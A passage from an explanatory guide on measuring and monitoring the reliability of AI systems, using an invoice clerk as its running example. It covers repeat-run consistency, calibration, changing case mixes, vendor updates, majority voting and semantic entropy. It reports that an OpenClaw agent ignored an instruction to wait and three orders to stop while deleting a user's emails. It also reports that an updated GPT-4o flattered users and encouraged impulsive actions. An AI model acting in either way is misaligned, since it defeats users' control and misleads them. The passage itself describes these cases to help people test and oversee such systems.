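In recent models, especially Claude models, the confidence ratings are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they more closely match the share of tasks that succeed. Discrimination, the ability of the ratings to separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at this. An agent's ratings can therefore correctly put its success rate at 70 percent without indicating which 30 percent of tasks will fail.

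Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. They tried only one harness on each set, and a different one could change the results. A language model judged the safety violations, and the choice and weighting of the measures are partly subjective. The researchers also think that setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for the best accuracy.

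### Whether more capability will be enough

Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. But the newest models they tested date from April and May 2026, and scores on the DeepMind exam have risen since then. In OpenAI's Sol line, the share of families with all sixteen runs correct rose from 54.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.1 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6 percent. A prompt was included in the exam only if a panel of models made errors on it. None of the models listed here was on that panel, but the older ones may share more weaknesses with the models that were.

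Part of that fast progress is a real drop in run-to-run variation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91.5 percent of prompts at least once in four runs and 81.9 percent all four times, a difference of 9.6 points. The difference for GPT-6.2 Sol is 2.6 points.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more accurate guarantees consistency only once they are always right. No current model is always right on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Until then, two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. On the DeepMind exam, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 have nearly the same accuracy, 68.7 and 66.6 percent, but the Claude model got all sixteen runs right on 32.9 percent of families, against 18.6 percent for the Gemini model.

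For a system with accuracy $a$, pass^k can be anywhere from $a^k$ to $a$. At 90 percent accuracy, pass^4 is between 66 and 90 percent. At 99 percent, it is between 96 and 99 percent, which leaves little room for inconsistency over four runs. But if a hundred customers ask the same question, a system with 99 percent accuracy could have a pass^100 anywhere from 37 to 99 percent. Better models therefore reduce the problem for light use, but consistency still has to be measured for heavy use.

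The two studies also tested different things. The DeepMind exam consists of single questions with short answers, while the Princeton tasks take many steps in changing environments. The recent gains are good evidence that models have become more consistent at answering simple questions, but weaker evidence that an agent will be consistent when it has to log in to three suppliers' websites.

### When the instructions are the problem

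*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap on longer tasks and investigates its causes. It tested an agent that operates a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, based on GPT-5, a model from 2025. The agent attempted each task in OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop jobs, ten times. It solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent every time, so on about 42 percent of the tasks it succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

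To test whether the random draw caused the inconsistency, the researchers took three smaller open models, set the temperature to zero and made the arithmetic repeatable, as the previous section described. Two models improved. One of them, OpenCUA, went from solving 12.5 percent of tasks on all three runs to 18.0 percent. The third, a Qwen model, fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent. None became fully consistent. Small changes on the screen can also make an agent less consistent. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

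Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each task to state exactly what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved on all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61.2 to 67.3 percent, and a third model, Kimi 2.5, gained less. The researchers could see the grading program as they wrote the clearer versions, so an ordinary user should expect a smaller benefit. Still, some apparent inconsistency comes from instructions that have two reasonable readings. If a supplier offers a discount for early payment, "find the amount payable" could mean the full price or the discounted one, and a system that alternates between them isn't exactly making mistakes. The clerk can fix this by adding a sentence to the instructions.

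### When the input is the problem

A system can also pass every repeat test and still give the same person very different answers, because people don't always describe themselves the same way. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied this with financial advice in *Same Person, Different Advice*. A US survey asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41 percent changed their answer. The researchers gave seven language models the details of 800 of these households and asked what share of their savings to put in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with nothing else changed.

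On average, a household's two recommendations differed by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Among households that had changed their answer, the difference was 24 to 35 points. Submitting the same prompt twice changed the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so a tester who only reran identical prompts would have found little inconsistency.

The models may not be at fault, since someone who wants less risk should hold fewer stocks, and a human adviser would also respond to the answer. Some people may have had good reason to change their minds, because the 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys. But a separate group, asked twice within six months with no crisis in between, still produced swings of 11 to 18 points. Bakshi and colleagues measured only the recommendations and don't claim to know which was right or to have shown that anyone lost money.

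The researchers tried two remedies that bear on other uses of AI. Adding a note that such answers are unreliable reduced the swings for most models, but it also moved the recommendations for all clients toward the middle of the risk range. Clients who had said they would take no risk were advised to hold 22 percent stocks instead of 4. Asking the client about the change worked far better. In a scripted test, the client's answer moved by one level. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the new answer, the advice still followed it. Real clients' replies are often less clear than the scripted ones.

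The same invoice can also be entered in different ways. Two employees may photograph it at different angles, or one may type "net 30" in the notes field and the other leave it blank. The clerk should include such differences in the test because they will occur in use.

### A protocol for the clerk

For a task like reading invoices, a reasonable test uses about 100 cases, with the original and three variants of each, and runs every version six times. That makes 2,400 runs, but a person has to establish the right answer only once per case, and a short program can then compare every run with it.

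1. Choose 100 past documents from as many suppliers as possible and include plenty of the awkward kinds, such as credit notes. Write down the right figure for each before running anything.
2. Record the model version, the settings and the full instructions, and test the system exactly as people will use it. A test at temperature zero is of little use if the live system runs at another setting.
3. Make three variants of each case that leave the right answer unchanged. One could reword the instructions, one could change the format of dates or amounts, and one could use a poorer scan or the notes that a different employee might enter.
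4. Run every version six times, spread over several days and times of day, because the load on the provider's servers can affect the answers.
5. Sort the cases into those the system always gets right, those it sometimes gets right and those it never gets right, and read through the failures.

Six runs per case are enough to estimate pass^4 over the whole set, but not to show that the system is reliable on any particular invoice. Six runs will miss an error that occurs on one run in ten more often than not, so it makes sense to run the largest payments twenty times. If money is short, it is better to reduce runs than cases, because the sample size for a confidence bound is the number of cases, not the number of runs. Each case still needs at least two or three runs.

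Suppose that on the original versions the system gets 90 invoices right on all six runs, 6 invoices right on five of the six, and 4 invoices wrong every time. Its accuracy is 95 percent. Its pass^4 is 92 percent, because each of the 6 inconsistent invoices counts as a third of a success. Its pass@4 is 96 percent, so even a perfect method of picking the best of four runs would add only one percentage point to the accuracy. The clerk will gain more by finding out what the 4 invoices it always gets wrong have in common and giving that kind of invoice to a person.

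A test report should give the number of cases and runs, the accuracy, pass^k with the value of $k$, the sizes of the three groups, and the share of cases that the system got right in every variant. Runs without an answer should count as failures, since the clerk would have to do that invoice by hand. The report should also give separate results for each kind of case, because a high overall accuracy can hide poor results on a rare kind. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested 13 models on industrial data analysis in which an early check sometimes shows that the planned next step would be invalid. The models made the right decision 92 percent of the time when they should have gone ahead, and 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In a test with nine decisions of the first kind for every one of the second, their overall accuracy would be 85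 percent.

To compare the system before and after a change in its instructions, the clerk should run both versions on the same cases and look at the ones that switched between reliable and unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that became fully consistent, $g$, and the tasks that stopped being fully consistent, $l$, and compute $(g-l)^2/(g+l)$. If the change made no difference, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time. If 12 invoices became reliable and 4 became unreliable, the result is 4, just enough to believe that the new instructions are better. The clerk should still check the 4 that got worse, because one of them could be an important bill such as the rent.

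## Whether the next case and the system still match the record

In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her Mac mini. For weeks it did well on a test inbox. In February she pointed it at her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she tells it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it keeps trashing old messages. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

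Accounts of the damage differ. The reporter Sharon Goldman writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD incident entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, which has an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue thinks the important difference between the two inboxes was size. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, the software compresses the older part into a summary. Programmers call this process compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger it, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

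More successes on the test inbox would not have revealed this. Suppose the agent can hold 200,000 tokens and an email takes 500. A test inbox of 100 emails fills a quarter of the space, so the software never compresses anything and the instruction is always there. By the rule of three, ten thousand clean runs would put an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the failure rate, but only for inboxes of that size. A real inbox of 5,000 emails needs 2.5 million tokens, far more than the agent can hold. Yue could have found the problem by copying the test emails until there were thousands and running the agent a few times, since a summary might keep the instruction on one run and drop it on the next.

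She also learned little from the good weeks about whether the agent would obey an order to stop. People seldom give that order to an agent that is behaving well, so a run of successes may not include one.

### How the mix of cases changes the failure rate

Yue's record contained no cases like her real inbox. More often, a record includes the difficult kind of case, but in the wrong proportion. Engineers use the term *operational profile* for the kinds of cases a system handles in actual use and how often each occurs. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the work and the system fails on a share $q_i$ of cases of that kind, the overall failure rate is $\sum_i p_i q_i$.

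Suppose the invoice system fails on 1 percent of domestic invoices and 20 percent of invoices in foreign currencies. Head office receives few foreign-currency invoices, but a branch that handles imports receives many.

| | Head office | Import branch |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoices, per 100 documents | 98 | 60 |
| Foreign-currency bills, per 100 documents | 2 | 40 |
| Overall failure rate | 1.4% | 8.6% |
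| Chance of no error in 100 documents | 24% | about 1 in 14,000 |

Head office has a fair chance of getting a perfect record with this system. If it then recommends the system to the branch, the branch can expect about nine errors in its first hundred documents.

Which of two systems is better can also depend on the mix. A rival that fails on 3 percent of each kind of document would be worse for head office but much better for the branch. If the vendor gives separate figures for each kind, each office can work out its own failure rate.

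### What a record supports when the mix changes

The clerk usually knows only that the record is clean, not the true failure rates. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what can be concluded from such a record when the future mix differs from the tested one. They had nuclear protection systems in mind, for which the standard calculation assumes the two mixes are the same.

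Their method looks for the worst set of failure rates that the clean record still allows. If the tests included $n_i$ cases of kind $i$, a clean record at 95 percent confidence roughly requires

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le 3.$$

This works like a budget. The worst case spends all of it on the kind of case that has the fewest tests for its share of future use, which gives

$$\text{failure rate} \le 3 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

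If the mixes match, every $p_i/n_i$ equals $1/n$ and the formula turns back into the rule of three.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1 percent. The rarest kind makes up only 0.2 percent of the tests, or six of them. If it turns out to make up 10.2 percent of demands in actual use, the bound rises to 4 percent. (The simple formula, which is deliberately cautious, gives 5.1 percent.) The 3,000 tests then provide about as much evidence as 75 tests chosen to match the new mix.

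Suppose a system has processed 100 documents at head office without error, 98 of them domestic invoices and 2 foreign bills. A system that failed on 78 percent of foreign bills would still have a 5 percent chance of getting both right. At an import branch where foreign bills are 40 percent of the work, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore 31 percent, compared with 3 percent at head office.

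Fixing this takes relatively few extra tests. Thirty more clean foreign bills would lower the branch's bound to 3.6 percent, while another thousand domestic invoices would leave it at 31 percent. In the five-kind example, 300 extra tests of the rarest kind limit the worst increase to a factor of 2.3 instead of 40. With 300 extra tests of every kind, the original bound still holds even if the share of any one kind rises by ten percentage points.

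The method assumes that the failure rate within each kind of case stays the same. If all thirty foreign bills were in euros, the clerk still knows little about how the system handles bills in yen, which have no pence or cents.

### A flight path that nobody had tested

The formula gives no useful limit for a kind of case that has never been tested. The Ariane 5 rocket described earlier was lost in such a case, when a number related to horizontal velocity grew too large for guidance software reused from Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how a fault in well-tried software went undetected.

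The number belonged to a routine that aligned the guidance unit before lift-off and produced no meaningful results after that. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it. The board presumed that the engineers had kept the feature because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

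During those 40 seconds, an Ariane 4 could not gain enough horizontal velocity to reach the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast and passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. A thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, just as more runs on the small inbox would not have helped Yue. The backup unit did not help because it ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

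The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these had physical limits or a large safety margin. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the guidance unit's specification. The full flight simulations used a stand-in for the guidance unit, partly because the engineers considered the real one fully qualified. According to the board, a ground test with simulated signals from the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

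One of its recommendations was to identify every assumption the software makes about the values it receives and check each against the conditions of use. A developer can inspect much of the software around a language model for such assumptions, because it is ordinary code, but nobody can read them out of the model itself. For what can't be inspected, the clerk can look for anything that has been small, short or rare in every case so far, and try some cases where it isn't.

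### Which class does the next case belong to?

These calculations assume that somebody has already sorted the cases into kinds. Sorting them is hard because every case belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose the record has grown to 400 documents with 8 errors, and the next document is a scanned bill in euros from a supplier called Moreau.

| Class | Cases in the record | Errors | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
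|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 400 | 8 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Scans | 100 | 6 | 6% | 11.5% |
| Bills from Moreau | 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Scanned bills in euros | 5 | 1 | 20% | 66% |
| Scanned bills in euros from Moreau | 0 | – | unknown | none |

Every row uses the same record, but the answer ranges from 0 to 20 percent. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice is sensible but doesn't settle the matter here, because the class of scans and the class of bills from Moreau overlap and neither contains the other.

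In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raise a similar problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer results. Conee and Feldman ask which process should be judged for reliability. Someone who sees a maple tree through a window is using vision, but also vision in daylight and the identification of trees by leaf shape, and each of these has its own success rate. If the description is so narrow that it fits only one occasion, the process is right either always or never, and there are no past cases to show which. A very broad description groups a careful look with a hasty glance. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists have no principled way to pick the right description.

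Some reliabilists reply that the context of the question determines which group of cases is relevant. That helps the clerk up to a point. Once the clerk knows that scans fail more often, the figure for all documents is of little use in deciding whether to pay this bill. But the context doesn't settle whether to use the figure for scans or the one for Moreau's bills.

Conee and Feldman may well be right that no single class is the correct one. The clerk can often decide anyway, by seeing whether the plausible classes lead to different decisions. If the clerk would check a bill this large whether the failure rate was 6 percent or 20 percent, it doesn't matter which figure is better. If the decision would change, the disagreement between the classes is a good reason to check this bill and to test more like it.

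The clerk can also combine two classes, using the priors from the section on runs of successes. The clerk might count the experience with scans as 20 earlier cases, 1.2 of them failures. Adding Moreau's 20 clean bills gives an estimated failure rate of 1.2/40, or 3 percent. The weight of 20 is a judgment, and someone who thinks Moreau's bills are unlike other scans should choose a smaller weight.

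### Choosing a class and spotting a case outside it

A useful class groups cases that the system is likely to handle alike, which may not be the ones that look alike to a person. "Sorting an inbox" seemed like one task to Yue, but the agent handled it differently when the input exceeded a certain length. Useful details to record for each case include the input's length, format, language and source, the tools the system used, and the number of steps it took.

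The clerk should then compare failure rates along each of these lines and split a class where the rates clearly differ. The clerk should define the classes before looking at the latest results. Otherwise, the clerk may be tempted to explain away each error by giving it a class of its own ("that one was a blurry scan from a new supplier"), and the remaining record will always look perfect. A clerk who discovers a new class through an error should test it on fresh cases.

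A short program can catch many of the cases that fall outside the record. For each property the clerk records, it stores the range or list of values in the checked cases, and it sends a new case to a person if any value falls outside that range or list. If the longest invoice in the record has 6 pages, a 40-page one goes to a person, as does the first bill in yen. A similar rule could have paused Yue's agent as soon as the inbox was bigger than any it had handled.

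The clerk can also estimate how often new kinds of case will turn up. Using a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the clerk divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of cases. If four suppliers each appear exactly once among a hundred invoices, about 4 percent of coming invoices should be from suppliers whose invoices the system has not processed before, provided the flow of work stays the same.

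Range checks miss differences in any property that nobody recorded, and they can miss new combinations of familiar properties. For example, the record may include long documents and scans but no long scans. The program should therefore also check pairs of properties that seem likely to interact, and a person should look at a few random cases that pass every check.

### When the system changes under the same name

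Sometimes the new case is ordinary but the system has changed. Customers know about a new version if it has a new name, but some changes are harder to see. Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of such changes in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the computers and software that ran its Claude models.

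- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. A routine change on August 29 in how the company spread its traffic made things worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the figure was 16 percent.
- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit. A few users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
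- Also from August 25, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline users were reporting, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

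A clerk would also have struggled to find the fault. If each request independently has a 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, a test of 100 invoices has a 45 percent chance of missing the fault, and the system may still process a misrouted invoice correctly. The requests weren't fully independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one. A clerk who tested all 100 invoices in one conversation might therefore have met the fault on nearly all of them or on none. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

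The clerk could not have relied on a prompt announcement either. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic reported in its public status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its agent products. The underlying models had not changed. On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits, then reversed the decision on April 7 after users objected. On March 26 it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On April 16 the company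 added an instruction to keep replies short, then removed it four days later when a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

The second of these resembles Yue's accident. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, but it appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle and then resumed. Anthropic says the changes didn't affect its API, which programmers use to reach the models directly. So two customers using Claude Opus 4.6 in March could have had very different experiences, depending on the product. The clerk's record should name the product and its version as well as the model.

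OpenAI's case shows that whether a record still holds after an update depends on what the checks measured. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

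OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released it. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. Someone who had used GPT-4o only to copy figures from invoices might have seen no difference, but someone who asked it whether to quit a job could no longer judge its next answer by a year of sensible ones, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

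### Asking the same questions every day

These changes are easier to notice if somebody keeps asking the same questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began doing this for the public in 2026. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, staff put a fixed set of questions to leading models every day, record the replies, and score them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, balance on civic questions, and consistency over time and across wordings.

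The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks. Staff marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

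A system's record can also go out of date because the world changes, which you couldn't tell from the model's name or settings. A chatbot that correctly stated the amount of a benefit in March might give the same figure in May, after the government has raised it. A good record on questions about laws, prices or officeholders is therefore useful only for a limited time, even if the system never changes.

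Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to measure how often a chatbot is wrong in general. Asking them every day is better for detecting change. One wrong answer could be chance, but if a model answers a question correctly for six weeks and then gets it wrong every day, that suggests a lasting change in the model, its sources or the facts.

The clerk could run 20 old invoices every morning and have a program compare the figures with the known answers. Suppose the system normally gets 1 percent of them wrong, errors are independent, and the clerk investigates whenever there are two or more in a morning. There will be a false alarm about once in 59 mornings. If the error rate jumps to 10 percent, the clerk has a 61 percent chance of noticing on the first morning and a 94 percent chance within three. If it rises only to 2 percent, the chance on any morning is 6 percent. It helps to include invoices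 that the system gets right on most runs but not all, because a small decline will show there first.

### When to test again

After a change, the clerk has to decide how much the old record still counts. Say it consists of 1,000 clean invoices, and the vendor announces an update that has a 10 percent chance of changing the system so much that the clerk should start again with the uniform prior. Before any new test, the chance of an error on the next invoice is

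$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1002}+0.1\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 5.1\%.$$

Nearly all of that chance of error comes from the second term, so a record of 100,000 clean invoices would barely lower it. Testing the updated system helps much more. After 20 clean invoices, the chance of an error on the next one falls to about 0.12 percent, because a badly damaged system would probably have made at least one error in those 20.

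Small declines take more tests to rule out. If the 10 percent chance is of a rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 2 percent, 20 invoices without an error lower that chance only to 7 percent, and about 200 lower it to 0.2 percent. A quick test is therefore enough for a task where only a large decline would matter, but the clerk should rerun the full set for a task where a 2 percent failure rate would be too high.

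After nearly any change, the invoices in the old record and their correct answers can also serve as the new test, and the ones the old system got wrong are good to try first. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of change.

| Change | What survives of the old record | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a name such as "latest" that now leads to another model | The test cases. The old success rate is only a weak prior. | The full set, with repeated runs |
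| Notice of a serving fault | Results from before the fault began. Results from during it describe a faulty system. | A sample after the repair, plus any important decisions made during the fault |
| New reasoning effort or other setting | The test cases, and a rough idea of which kinds are hard | The full set, or at least the cases that used to vary between runs |
| Reworded instructions, including the vendor's own | Less than the small edit suggests, since rewording alone can change results | The full set, comparing old and new versions case by case |
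| New tool or permission | Results for work that doesn't involve it, if the instructions are otherwise the same | Tasks that use the tool, in a copy where mistakes do no harm, and the command to stop |
| Longer inputs, a new supplier or a new currency | Everything about the familiar kinds, nothing certain about the new one | A few dozen cases of the new kind |
| A different mix of familiar kinds | The failure rate for each kind | Extra cases of any kind that has grown and had few tests. Recalculate the overall rate. |
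| New tax rules, prices or other facts | Evidence that the system reads documents correctly, but not the answers that depended on the old facts | Cases that depend on the new facts, with new correct answers |
| No known change | Most of it, with less certainty as time passes | The short daily set, and the full set every few months |

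## How to judge one answer: confidence, agreement and independent checks

Even an up-to-date record of similar cases gives the clerk only an error rate. If the system misreads 1 invoice in 100, the clerk can't tell from the record whether it misread the invoice on the desk. The clerk needs evidence about this particular figure. The easiest evidence to get comes from the system itself, which can attach a probability to its answer or produce the answer again. Stronger evidence comes from a source that doesn't share the system's mistakes, such as the purchase order.

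### What a model's stated confidence is worth

The clerk can ask the system for the probability that each figure is right. Researchers often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right nine times in ten scores 0.09 if it always states 90 percent and 0.10 if it always states 100 percent.

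ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, graded 15 leading models this way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on easy ones. A stated 90 percent may therefore be too low for an ordinary invoice and too high for a credit note, so the clerk should compare stated confidence with results separately for each kind of document.

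Part of the overconfidence comes from the conversation presenting the answer as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's. The models were up to 26 percent more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a probability improved calibration by up to 26 percent. The clerk can try this by pasting the figure into a new conversation, though it may work less well on commercial models.

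A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity contains well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that stated confidence is almost unrelated to that information. Researchers can read the activity in an open model, but customers of a commercial service usually can't.

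Even with perfectly calibrated confidence ratings, the clerk might not know which invoices to check, as with the agents whose ratings were well calibrated but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong. It marks 940 figures as certain, 40 of them wrong, and 60 as doubtful, 10 of them wrong. The clerk should check the doubtful figures, since 17 percent of them are wrong. But 4.3 percent of the certain figures are also wrong, barely below the 5 percent for all invoices, so checking only the doubtful ones would miss 40 of the 50 errors.

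### Asking the same model again

Repeated runs give the clerk something to compare. The simplest way to use them is majority voting, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced under the name self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. Run the question many times with the random draw on, so that the reasoning takes different routes.
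3. Ignore the reasoning and take the final answer that occurs most often.

Wang and colleagues expected different lines of correct reasoning to reach the same answer, and mistaken ones to reach different answers. Taking the most common answer from 40 runs per question raised the PaLM model's accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Current models are far better at such problems, but voting still gives the right answer only when that answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

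Suppose each run has an 80 percent chance of giving the right figure for a certain invoice, independently of the other runs. A majority of five is right if at least three runs are right:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.94.$$

Voting reduces the chance of an error on that invoice from 20 percent to 6 percent. But if the system usually gets an invoice wrong, voting makes an error more likely. The table covers only the case where all the wrong runs give the same figure.

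| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |

More runs make the result of the vote more certain, whether the most common answer is right or wrong. If four runs in five give the pre-tax figure, a vote over 25 runs will almost guarantee that the clerk pays that figure.

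The clerk can't tell from an average accuracy of 80 percent whether voting will help. Suppose the system gets 75 of 100 invoices right on every run and has a one-in-five chance on each run of getting each of the other 25 right. Its accuracy is 80 percent, but voting over five runs lowers it to about 76 percent, because correct answers on the difficult invoices are usually outvoted.

This also happens with real models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied voting by small models on hard science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for another, according to figures reported in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). The level of agreement between a few runs did not predict which questions these would be.

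A right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. If four runs in ten give 1,440 pounds and the other six give six different figures, 1,440 wins by three votes. Althoubi measured agreement among wrong answers as the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. If three wrong runs give 1,200 and a fourth gives 1,140, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 50 percent.

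Althoubi then tested two open Qwen3 models with written reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made the wrong answers more alike. For the larger model on 500 mathematics problems, the measure rose from 30 to 49 percent. With reasoning, the share of problems that a model usually got wrong also fell by a factor of 2.7, which roughly offset the harm to voting. But if a reasoning model gets an invoice wrong twice, the two wrong figures are more likely to match, and the clerk may mistake the match for confirmation.

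Giving more weight to confident runs doesn't solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Figures either match or don't, but two sentences can have the same meaning in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings:

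1. Run the question about ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, a judgment they leave to a language model. "You owe 1,440 pounds" and "The total payable is 1,440 pounds" belong together.
3. Find the share $p_c$ of the answers in each group. (One version of the method uses the model's own probabilities instead of counts.)
4. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$.

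The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), five runs on a multiple-choice question gave D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein on one run and give the name with one wrong letter on the next. They tested 30 combinations of tasks and models. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version of the method that ignores meaning.

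The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others, the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm. Someone has to decide how precise the answer needs to be.

A more serious gap, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that semantic entropy cannot detect errors the model repeats on every run. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on questions about common misconceptions, where models tend to repeat the popular mistake. A wrong answer had higher entropy than a correct one only 58 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question on which all five runs gave the same wrong answer, so the entropy was zero, as it would be if all five had given the same correct answer. The clerk has good reason to check a figure when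 the runs disagree, but agreement rules out only errors that vary between runs.

### Asking a different model

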